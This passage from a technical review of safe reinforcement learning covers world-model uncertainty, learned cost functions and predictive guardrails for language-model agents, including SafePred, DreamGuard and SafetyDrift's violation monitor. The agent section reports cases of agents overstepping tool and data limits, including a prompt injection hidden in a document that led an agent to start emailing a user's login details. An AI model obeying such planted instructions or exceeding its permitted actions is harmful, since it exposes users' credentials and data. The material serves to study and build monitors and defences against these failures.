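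The overlap is useful for comparing latent states, but it doesn't predict how often a real filter will refuse a safe action. The figures above use 100 groups of latent states. With 200, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The trained classifiers could also distinguish steps within a group, so they refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from its input. A classifier that received the block's exact position still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder.

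Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one type of world model. About 17% of the recorded steps were hazards, so the separate encoder had roughly 16,000 unsafe examples to learn from. The delivery robot has one fall in five million steps, so a separate encoder might learn little from that one example.

### A limit on where to trust the model

Frauenknecht and colleagues use uncertainty to decide where an agent may rely on its world model. An agent that trains in imagination can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The possible gap between imagined and real reward depends on the largest prediction error in the region where the agent uses the model. They therefore end an imagined rollout when it enters an uncertain region or when small amounts of uncertainty have added up. This rule needs only the first assumption because it doesn't treat uncertainty as a measure of risk.

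With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. The result supports using uncertainty to make learning more efficient, but it isn't a test of safety. The method assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn the real dynamics and has no consistent bias where its uncertainty is low. The drift in Dreamer's world model violates the second assumption, so the evidence is stronger for models that predict physical quantities than for long rollouts in a latent space.

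Engineers can also use uncertainty to decide where to collect more data. Hansen and Wang adapted their world model to ten new tasks with 50 extra trajectories per task. Before this training, a planner using the model scored 0.276 out of 1. It scored 0.325 when the extra trajectories were chosen for their high expected error, 0.228 when they were random, and 0.362 when they came from human players. Each score averages only three episodes per task, but the result fits the finding that errors are concentrated where data are scarce.

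| Use of uncertainty | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| End imagined rollouts | Reasonable for models of physical quantities, unreliable for long latent rollouts |
| Choose where to collect data | Supported in simulation, though entering uncertain places may itself be unsafe |
| Block unfamiliar actions | Useful when the recorded data avoid the hazards, as in UNISafe's car test |
| Widen a safety margin | Observed errors can reveal a change that ensemble disagreement misses |
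| Rank familiar actions by danger | Not supported by the navigation study |

A planner that needs to limit both predicted cost and model uncertainty can penalize them separately, as *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* does. In the familiar loading bay, the uncertainty penalty would be close to zero, so the planner would rely entirely on the predicted cost to avoid the open edge.

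## Risk forecasts for language-model agents

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When developers connect one to a browser, a terminal or an email account, it becomes an agent that acts through clicks, commands and messages. It can delete files or send customer data to the wrong person. Some of the harm shows up only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

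A guardrail is a safety filter for such an agent. A reactive guardrail evaluates an action using only what is visible when the agent proposes it. It would probably approve the Python change, because the change fixes the immediate problem. A predictive guardrail first uses a language model to forecast the action's consequences, then compares the forecast with written rules.

### Hazard knowledge from text

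The language model serves as the world model here. It learned enough about software in pretraining, its original training on general text, to predict that clicking "Format" in a word processor opens a menu, even if nobody has trained it on that program. Earlier systems such as WebDreamer used the same ability to choose between actions on web pages. The forecast is a few sentences of text, whereas a robot's world model outputs positions and speeds.

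Unlike the delivery robot's hazard predictor, a predictive guardrail doesn't need a record of past accidents, because its information about hazards comes mainly from its rules and pretraining. It could therefore block an agent's first attempt to delete an audit log. But it can miss a hazard that neither source covers, and an accident doesn't improve it unless someone adds a rule or retrains the model. It also interprets its rules again for every action, whereas PROCO's language model turned a written rule into a fixed program.

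### How a forecast changes the plan

SafePred appeared in February 2026. It uses a language model to extract rules from safety documents and merge duplicates, and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. For each proposed action, the world model receives the rules, the task, a text description of the screen, up to seven past steps and the agent's current plan.

It then writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action helps or hinders the rest of the task and whether anyone could undo it. The long-term forecast is a single judgement rather than a simulated series of screens, because errors would build up over a long simulation.

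The world model also lists the rules that the action would break, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score. In the published cases, SafePred blocks any action that scores above 0.7. The agent then receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, and revises both its action and its plan, so the warning also affects later steps.

In one case, the agent was formatting a document in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to email the user's login details. The agent started to write an email. SafePred scored the action 0.8, blocked it and added a reminder to the plan to ignore unrelated instructions. In another case, the agent was about to type the word "password" at an administrator prompt. After SafePred blocked the action, the agent waited for the user to enter the real password.

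Other blocked actions were merely unproductive. An agent that kept reopening the same bookmark window also got a score of 0.8, because repeating the step didn't help with the task. SafePred therefore serves partly as advice on how to do the task, which helps explain why its agents also completed more tasks.

### Safer results from few long-term tasks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP. Both benchmarks include hidden instructions from attackers, and OS-Harm also includes mistakes the agent makes on its own. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail by some of the same researchers, used the same language model as SafePred to check actions.

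| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred took three times as long as the agent without a guardrail and used 1.9 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Chen and colleagues also gave it rules from the benchmarks' own papers, so the rules suited the tests better than a company's general safety policy would.

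The evidence for long-term foresight comes from the 44 OS-Harm tasks in which harm might appear later. The agent followed the rules on 41 of them without a guardrail, on 41 with HarmonyGuard and on all 44 with SafePred. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast from SafePred, the number fell back to 41. They report that SafePred completed 35% of these tasks, but that seems to be the overall result copied by mistake, since 35% of 44 isn't a whole number. The other results imply that it completed 11, compared with 10 without the long-term forecast. The forecast may well help, but this test shows a gain of only three tasks in safety and one in completion.

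In a separate test, each guardrail labelled recorded web actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so forecasting made little difference to labelling accuracy.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred with a newer agent, GPT-5.1, on 100 simulated tasks. Compared with using no guardrail, SafePred raised the number of safe outcomes on the 48 unsafe tasks from nine to 20, but lowered the number of harmless tasks completed from 49 to 35 out of 52. Lin and colleagues were comparing SafePred with their own guardrail, so they had little reason to tune it well. Still, the drop in harmless tasks completed suggests that the gains in task completion on OS-Harm and WASP don't carry over to every agent.

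### A smaller model that copies the forecasts

Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, to make the forecasts. They collected 1,575 forecasts that larger models had written for OS-Harm tasks and trained SafePred-8B on 1,417 of them. The training data are predictions rather than recorded outcomes, so if a larger model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the smaller one learns the same mistake.

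The agent followed the rules on 94% of OS-Harm tasks with SafePred-8B, compared with 92% and 93% with two models of the same family that lacked this training. It completed 23% of the tasks with SafePred-8B, about the same as with no guardrail. The training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, and Chen and colleagues do not describe separating the training tasks from the test tasks, so familiarity with the tasks may explain part of the small gain.

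### Comparing advice with blocking

These tests measure a whole guardrail, so they don't show whether the forecast makes the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the steps separately in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four agent models with no forecast, with an advisory forecast that the agent could request and ignore, and with a forecast that could block actions. After a block, the agent had to propose another action, which the guardrail also checked. By default, the same language model acted as the agent and made the forecasts.

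The office tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores safety by deducting points when an agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where "safe success" means the agent completed the task and passed the benchmark's safety checks. Each cell gives the results with no forecast, an advisory forecast and a blocking forecast, in that order.

| Agent model | Office safety score | Office completion score | Household safe success, % | Household task success, % |
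|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

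Blocking raised all four models' office safety scores by 3 to 10 points. GLM gained the most but also lost 8 points in task completion. On the household tasks, blocking clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM's rate of safe success fell by 7 percentage points.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success on the household tasks fell by 5.5 points when forecasts were available, but it never requested one, so the drop must be due to chance or the mere presence of the forecasting tool. In the office tests, Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 76.8, 77.4 or 78.8 depending on the comparison, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking is hard to distinguish from chance.

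Advisory forecasts often changed what the agents did without making it safer. The agents requested at least one forecast on 25% to 47% of the office tasks, and changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the forecasts. But these changes corrected an unsafe action 0% to 20% of the time.

Using a different model for the forecasts didn't solve the problem. When Gemini or DeepSeek made the forecasts for Qwen, advice lowered Qwen's safety score by 5 to 6 points. Blocking raised it by 3 to 4 points, less than the 8 points gained when Qwen made its own forecasts.

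Blocking also increased token use, because every check sends the rules and history to the forecaster again and every rejection makes the agent replan. The average office task used about 850,000 tokens with blocking and 135,000 without forecasts, a ratio of 6.3. On household tasks, the ratio was about 3.2.

### Which risks the forecasts miss

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts on recorded runs, so the forecasts could not affect an agent's actions. Across the two benchmarks, seven language models predicted whether the current action or a particular later one would break a rule. Counting the current action as the first, they predicted as far as the sixth action in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

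Accuracy was often fairly high even when recall was low, because most recorded actions were safe. Models could also detect a risk but identify the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues measured rule agreement by taking every action marked as risky in either the record or the forecast, and counting how often both included at least one of the same broken rules. After the first action, recall and rule agreement fell sharply for several models, although accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps.

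Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of predicting what the agent will do, rather than from a failure to recognise hazards. To predict whether the sixth action will break a rule, the forecaster must also predict the actions leading up to it. Suppose the agent drafts a report and could then either remove the customers' names or publish it as it is. If the forecaster predicts that the agent will remove the names and the agent publishes them, it will miss the violation, even if it correctly classifies publishing them as forbidden.

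A direct forecast judges a later action immediately, while a step-by-step forecast first predicts the actions and results leading up to it. Neither was consistently better. With Qwen3.5-27B and the task's own rules, the step-by-step forecast of the sixth office action was more accurate overall but had lower recall than the direct one.

The forecasters received either the rules for the task, rules extracted from a set of training examples or, for household tasks only, general safety advice. For example, a task's own rule might allow only a summary without personal details, while an extracted rule might require the agent to remove restricted fields before any external release. Extracted rules are the closest equivalent here to the robot's learning from its record, except that they are added to the forecaster's input and the model doesn't change.

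Giving the forecaster the task's own rules could improve recall and help it identify the right rule, though it didn't always give the highest accuracy. Recall was especially weak on household tasks when the forecaster used rules extracted from past examples or general advice. Extracted rules can transfer to new tasks in principle, but in these tests they weren't a dependable substitute for rules written for the task.

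### Why a wrong forecast can still look safe

In the office tests with blocking, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to find out whether agents use their content. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or damaged its key words. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

These four changes left the risk verdict in place, so the guardrail still blocked the actions that the forecaster rated dangerous. Qwen's result therefore shows that an agent can be safer without a useful explanation, but not that the forecast as a whole was useless. The explanation probably helped Qwen find an acceptable alternative and finish the task. For Gemini, removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with irrelevant text lowered both scores.

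Another change also reversed the verdict, so the guardrail blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

| Feedback | Qwen | Gemini | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
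| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Normal blocking forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

Reversed forecasts led to the highest safety scores. If 5% of an agent's proposed actions are dangerous, a perfectly reversed guardrail blocks the other 95%. The agent gets almost nothing done, so it has few chances to break a rule. Some of the safety gain from an ordinary guardrail could also come from the agent doing less. Comparing it with a guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random would show how much, but Zhao and colleagues did not include that comparison.

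The sandbox experiment suggests that better information can help some agents. Gemini's safety score was 10 points higher with sandbox results than with forecasts, and it completed slightly more of its work, but Qwen and GLM didn't become safer. A sandbox also tests only one action at a time, so an agent can pass the check and still break a rule later.

A household case shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster flagged the live strip but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

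### Forecasters trained on recorded runs

Some forecasters learn from recorded agent behaviour. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, collected 357 runs of a language-model agent on simulated office and technical tasks. They tracked the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They then used twelve handwritten rules to convert these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

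From 285 of the runs, they estimated a table $P$ of the chances of moving from one level to another in a single step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$:

$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps})=\big[P^h\big]_{i,\text{violated}}.$$

From the mild level, an agent's chance of breaking a rule is 13% in one step, about 24% within two and 46% within five. The model also predicts that every agent will eventually break a rule, but only because the model has no state for finishing a task.

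With a separate table for each type of task, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations in the test runs, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on four of 34 safe runs. But the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only six of 157 technical runs. Raising an alarm on every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% of violations in the full dataset, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The test therefore provides little evidence that the monitor learned to recognise dangerous behaviour within a task.

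Lin and colleagues trained their guardrail, DreamGuard, on the same collection of runs. DreamGuard uses a small world model to predict the next latent state, then estimates the immediate hazard and the risk built up so far. So that it also learns from the steps before a violation, they gave those steps labels that shrink with distance: 1 for the step just before, about 0.51 for two steps before and 0.26 for three. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for SafePred.

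DreamGuard caught 96% of unsafe runs in the SafetyDrift test and raised false alarms on 4% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe runs. The results on these three benchmarks are a better guide to how it would perform on new tasks, because a model trained on SafetyDrift could learn to rely on the type of task.

Related forecasters predict somewhat different failures. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) covers harmful requests that a user spreads over several harmless-looking messages. Its forecaster predicted 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.4 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) predicts whether a web agent will fail at its task rather than whether it will do harm.

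A brief literature search found no forecaster trained on incidents from agents in real use. The SafetyDrift runs were simulated, and more than half of them contained a violation. If only one run in 10,000 contained a violation, a monitor with SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate of 11.8% would raise about 1,180 false alarms for each violation.

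## How much hand design remains

The forecasters for language-model agents need rules written by people. Even SafetyDrift's monitor, which learned from recorded runs, relied on twelve handwritten rules to decide which runs contained a violation. Hazard predictors for robots can save an engineer much of the work of writing a cost function, but there too a person still decides what counts as harm.

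*ROSARL* (2023) points out that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, and recommends dropping the separate cost and designing a better reward. Engineers then write one function instead of two, but they still have to decide which outcomes it should penalize.

### Three claims about hand design

A researcher who says that a method needs little hand design could be making any of these claims:

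- **No dense cost shaping.** Engineers write a test for the harm itself, such as a fall, but no half-metre ring or graded cost around it.
- **No coded cost function.** People mark recorded steps or trips as unsafe, or state a rule in words, and nobody writes the cost as a formula.
- **No human definition of harm.** The agent works out for itself which outcomes are harmful.

Several methods support the claim about dense shaping. Dyna-SAuR, for example, needs only a set of failure states and some initial data, and learns which earlier states lead to failure.

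Fewer methods avoid a coded cost function. RLSF learns its cost from an evaluator's labels. PROCO is a borderline case because its cost is a program that a language model writes from a sentence.

All of these methods need a human definition of harm. A supervisor who marks a trip as unsafe is defining harm by example. Even for the filter that learned only from successful attempts to pull out a block, someone had to decide which attempts were successful.

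A "learned cost" can still depend on hand design. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats the cost function as known in its main theory, then extends the argument to a cost that the agent learns as part of its world model. The extension requires the cost to belong to a known family of functions, usually smooth ones, and the model to estimate its own uncertainty correctly. In the experiments, the agent learns the cost, but to do so it needs recorded cost values from a source other than the learned model.

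### What people still supply

The table lists the main human inputs to eight methods. A dash means the method doesn't depend on that input in any important way.

| Method | Definition of failure | Labels | Initial data | Verbal rule | Cost budget | Threshold or margin | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Evaluator's judgement | Each segment shown | – | – | Yes | Number of new states that prompts a request | – |
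| Cost redistribution | Supervisor's judgement | One per episode | Fixed record | – | Yes | – | – |
| UNISafe | Contained in the labels | Each recorded step | Fixed record | – | – | Target rate of false alarms | – |
| ITES | Coded danger zones | Computed from the code | 30,000 random steps | – | Yes | – | Equal mix of safe and unsafe states |
| ActSafe | Coded cost | – | A safe policy | – | Yes | Width of the plausible range | – |
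| Dyna-SAuR | Coded failure set | – | 30,000 or 4 million steps | – | – | Uncertainty threshold | Share of rollouts that start near a failure |
| PROCO | Contained in the rule | Up to 100 unsafe steps | Safe record | Yes | Zero | Share of the safe record to flag | Only rollouts with violations |
| SafePred | Contained in the rules | – | – | Yes | – | Risk score that blocks an action | – |

Every method needs a definition of failure. The other inputs can partly replace one another, so a method that needs no labels usually needs a test written in code or a rule stated in words.

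Some of these inputs are another form of dense shaping. In PROCO, for example, the language model adjusts the width of the danger zone until the zone covers the percentage of the safe record that Xue and colleagues specify. The engineer therefore sets the width indirectly, by choosing this percentage.

A learned cost can also create new settings to tune. RLSF tends to overestimate cost, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* tried adding a constant $\delta$ to the cost budget. Larger values of $\delta$ improved performance on a task in which a simulated car drives in a circle. But the safety guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

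The table leaves out the choice of sensors and state variables, which an engineer usually makes before training starts.

### Relearning a rule from its own labels

Simulator experiments can make a method look more independent of hand design than it is. CRAX, a 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, computes every cost from five kinds of coded constraint. A researcher can hide that code from the agent and train a cost predictor on labels instead, but the labels still come from the code.

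Suppose the hidden rule labels a situation unsafe whenever the robot is within half a metre of an obstacle. The predictor receives 1,000 labelled distances, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 5 metres. On average, the largest distance labelled unsafe and the smallest labelled safe are about 1 centimetre apart, so the predictor can place the threshold almost exactly and score nearly 100% on new examples. It has recovered a rule that someone already wrote, and its score doesn't show whether half a metre is a safe distance.

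The predictor also learns the rule's omissions. In CRAX's pushing task, the rule counts it as unsafe when the robot touches a hazard, but not when the block it pushes passes through one. A perfect predictor would therefore learn that the block's contact with hazards is harmless. If the block represented a crate of glass, that prediction would be wrong even though it matched every label.

Other rules don't describe harm. In the lifting task, a many-legged robot breaks the rule whenever a restricted foot touches the floor, and each harder level restricts one more leg. This usefully tests whether an algorithm can obey a constraint. But nobody would discover the rule by studying accidents, so learning it is no evidence that a predictor could identify real hazards.

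Labels also take almost no effort to produce in a simulator. CRAX runs at up to about a million steps per second, and Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, all labelled by the simulator. A person who labelled one step per second without a break would need almost 16 years to label as many. At the same rate, the almost 8 million labels for RLSF's goal-reaching task would take about 274 eight-hour days. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* acknowledges that human labels would contain more errors than its simulated ones.

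### A fair test of replacement

To find out whether a learned cost can replace the half-metre ring around the stairwell, the engineers would train the same learner with three different costs:

- the true cost, which is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise
- the half-metre ring, or another rule that a competent engineer might write before seeing any results
- a cost learned from labels or past falls

The engineers would then compare real falls, parcels delivered and hours of human work. They would have to include falls during training and hours spent on labelling, data collection and tuning. If they counted violations of the learned cost instead of real falls, a predictor that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

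The gap between the true cost and the learned cost shows how much the predictor's errors matter. The gap between the ring and the learned cost shows whether the predictor can replace the engineers' rule, and the gap between the true cost and the ring shows whether the engineers needed a dense rule. Because the true cost is so sparse, it may not give the best results.

To compare a learned cost fairly with another, researchers have to tune the learner's other settings equally well for each. On CRAX's pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a single setting, which limits how far each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. Rewards for three algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A researcher who tuned that setting only for the learned cost could easily mistake the resulting gain for a benefit of the cost itself.

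The engineers also need enough training runs. Tomilin and colleagues measured the 95% confidence interval around the average final score. With two runs, the interval extended about 90% of the average in each direction. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, then narrowed only slowly. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs.

### What the published comparisons leave out

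RLSF's experiments compare a learned cost function with the true one, using the same underlying learner. They don't include a plausible hand-written cost function, and they measure human effort in labels rather than hours.

The same paper also tested SIM, a method that imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones, both with the true cost and with only an evaluator's safety verdicts. In the circle task, SIM had a return of 46.1 and violations on 0.4% of steps with the true cost. With verdicts alone, the return fell to 22.3 and violations rose to 35.2%. For the half-cheetah, the return fell from 2,498 to 257, with almost no violations either way. The true-cost figures come from SIM's best run and the verdict-only figures from an average of six, so the gaps are partly due to how the paper reports results. Even so, a learner that works well with the true cost may work badly with less detailed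 feedback.

Xue and colleagues made a related comparison on one task, in which a four-legged robot must run around a circle without crossing the boundaries on either side. They gave FISOR, one of the algorithms that PROCO extends, many extra unsafe examples. PROCO had no violations and performed about as well as this version of FISOR, while FISOR without the extra examples had many violations.

The paper also compares the two methods' judgements of individual states. PROCO almost never rated a state as safe when the better-informed FISOR rated it as unsafe. This is evidence of high recall for unsafe states, though the paper calls it high precision. FISOR's judgements are also learned, so the two methods could share some errors.

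The navigation study tests replacement more directly, because it changed only the risk estimate, but its hand-written lidar margin was almost the true cost.

Many other experiments compare only learning algorithms. In CRAX, seven constrained algorithms receive the same coded cost. Across eight tasks at three difficulty levels, P3O earned the highest reward within the cost budget in eight of the 24 cases. PPO-Lagrangian did so in only two, but stayed within the budget in 96% of cases. These results help engineers choose an algorithm once they have a cost. The main comparison for Dyna-SAuR also tests complete algorithms, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from needing less hand design.

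None of these experiments includes all three costs.

### A learned look-ahead as the cost

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a hand-written cost with a learned one on a task where a car had to swerve around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road without losing control. At 15 metres per second on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car needs about 38 metres to stop, so a rule based only on current contact would warn far too late.

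The method starts with a hand-written safety function. One part, $\bar h_{\text{env}}$, measures how far the car is from overlapping the obstacle. The other, $\bar h_{\text{chassis}}$, measures how close the car is to losing stability. Both are negative when the car is safe, and a smooth version of the maximum combines them:

$$h=\frac1\kappa\ln\Big(e^{\kappa\bar h_{\text{env}}}+e^{\kappa\bar h_{\text{chassis}}}\Big).$$

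This approximation is always slightly larger than the true maximum, so it errs towards caution. With $\kappa=10$ and both parts at $-0.05$, the true maximum is $-0.05$, but the approximation gives about 0.02, which counts as unsafe.

The method then learns a reachability value $V$, an estimate of the worst value of $h$ on the path ahead if the driver responds as well as possible. It uses nearly the same update as PROCO's safety critic. The cost for training the driving policy is

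$$c=\min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{V}{\epsilon_V}\Big\}\Big\},$$

where $\epsilon_V$ is a positive constant. The cost is 0 while the car can still avoid danger and rises towards 1 as the predicted violation gets worse.

The data came from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres that five professional test drivers made in a real car. Jiang and colleagues added mirrored and shifted copies, which brought the total to about 4.4 million steps. About 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision, so the data contained many unsafe examples.

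In simulation, they trained the same algorithm with either the learned cost or a cost based directly on the current value of $h$. Both versions adjusted the penalty factor with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, its history and its trend. A third version used the learned cost with a simpler adjustment rule. The table gives results over ten random seeds.

| Cost | Penalty adjustment | No collision | Reached the goal | Highest $V$ | Average steering angle |
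|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned look-ahead | PID | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Hand-written, current state only | PID | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Learned look-ahead | Simpler rule | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 rad |

There were no collisions with either cost, so the learned cost didn't reduce them. To reach the goal, the car also had to return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far sideways. If each seed counts as one run, there were ten successes compared with seven, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The highest value of $V$ is also a biased measure of safety, because two of the three policies were trained on a cost calculated from $V$.

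The reward included hand-written penalties for collisions, leaving the road and turning too far. All three versions had these penalties, which may explain why none of them hit the obstacle. The safety function $h$ doesn't include the edge of the road, so some of the failures with the hand-written cost may have been cases of leaving the road, which neither cost covered.

The learned value may also be too optimistic for this policy. The recorded drivers could brake as well as steer, but the policy controlled only the steering, and a separate controller held the speed. $V$ could therefore rate a state as safe because a driver could have braked. The theory also allows for the worst possible disturbance, but training used only the next state that occurred.

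Jiang and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional planner and controller on a real car. Both avoided the obstacle. The new policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second and the peak turning rate from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. However, the paper appears to report only one run with each system, and the systems differ in much more than their costs, so the test is weak evidence that the learned cost was responsible.

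The method removes some dense shaping, because nobody has to work out by hand how early the car should swerve at each speed. But people still had to write the safety function and collect data from 300 emergency manoeuvres. The learned cost required more human work than the hand-written one, though it predicts future danger better.

### Learning how to trade reward against cost

Even with a good cost function, someone has to decide how much reward to give up to reduce the cost. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (2026) presents USB-RL, a method that tries to learn this trade-off. It compares pairs of long-term outcomes, without human labels for which is better, and learns a score that rises with reward and falls with cost. During planning, the agent removes unsafe imagined actions, then uses the score to rank the rest.

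Suppose the delivery robot has three possible plans. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with no violations, plan B delivers 8 with one violation, and plan C delivers 15 with one violation. A is better than B on both measures, and C is better than B because it delivers more with the same number of violations. But neither A nor C is better than the other on both measures.

A simple score such as

$$\text{score}=R-\lambda C,$$

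where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost, ranks B last for every positive $\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$, plan C beats A by 13 to 10. At $\lambda=8$, A beats C by 10 to 7. The rule that more reward and less cost are better therefore can't determine the trade-off. A learned score has to get it from something else, such as the mix of outcomes in the data or the design of the network. An engineer who doesn't choose $\lambda$ may be accepting a trade-off that nobody has examined.

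USB-RL aims to replace the hand-tuned weight between reward and cost, but it still needs a cost to compare outcomes and a test for which imagined actions to remove. The paper's abstract reports strong returns and substantially fewer violations on a range of safety benchmarks. It doesn't name the competing methods or give figures, so readers can't judge the size of the improvement from the abstract alone. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the method can work without a cost function.

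### Inferring constraints from expert behaviour

Engineers can also avoid labels by training the learner on demonstrations from experts who already respect the constraints. If skilled operators never drive the delivery robot past the stairwell, even though that is the shortest route, the learner can infer that something about the route is unacceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* points out that suitable demonstrations aren't always available, for example when a robot arm is built differently from a human body.

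A common approach assumes that the learner knows the reward and that experts prefer routes with more of it. If they choose among the permitted routes with some randomness, the probability of route $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted}}e^{r(\tau')}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the route's reward. The learner looks for the constraints that make the observed routes most likely.

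Suppose there are four routes, with rewards of 5 past the stairs, 4 through the loading bay, 3 through the lobby and 1 through the basement. The operators take the lobby route on all 20 recorded trips.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of choosing the lobby on one trip |
|---|---:|
| None | 9% |
| Stairs | 26% |
| Stairs and bay | 88% |
| Stairs, bay and basement | 100% |

In this model, forbidding another unused route can only make the observed trips more likely, so the best fit forbids every route the operators didn't take, including the basement, which may just be slow. Researchers therefore need to penalise extra constraints, and the size of the penalty affects which routes the learner forbids. If the true constraints cover only the stairs and the bay, the operators have about an 8% chance of never using the basement in 20 trips. A small penalty would lead the learner to forbid the basement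 anyway, while a large enough one would leave even the bay open.

The learner also has to work out why a route is forbidden. The operators' trips might fit "keep two metres from any stairwell", "stay out of the east wing" and "don't drive on tiles" equally well, and more trips of the same kind won't show which one is right. But in another building, with a carpeted stairwell in the west wing, only the stairwell rule would keep the robot safe.

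A wrong reward function causes a similar problem. If the lift to the basement is often out of order and the reward doesn't account for that, the learner may mistake a practical choice for a safety rule. Labels of unsafe events are less ambiguous than demonstrations of what people chose to do, because the labels record where harm occurred.

To tell the rules apart, the engineers need a case where the rules give different results, such as a tiled corridor far from any stairs. They could ask an operator whether the robot may drive there, but the answer would be a safety label.
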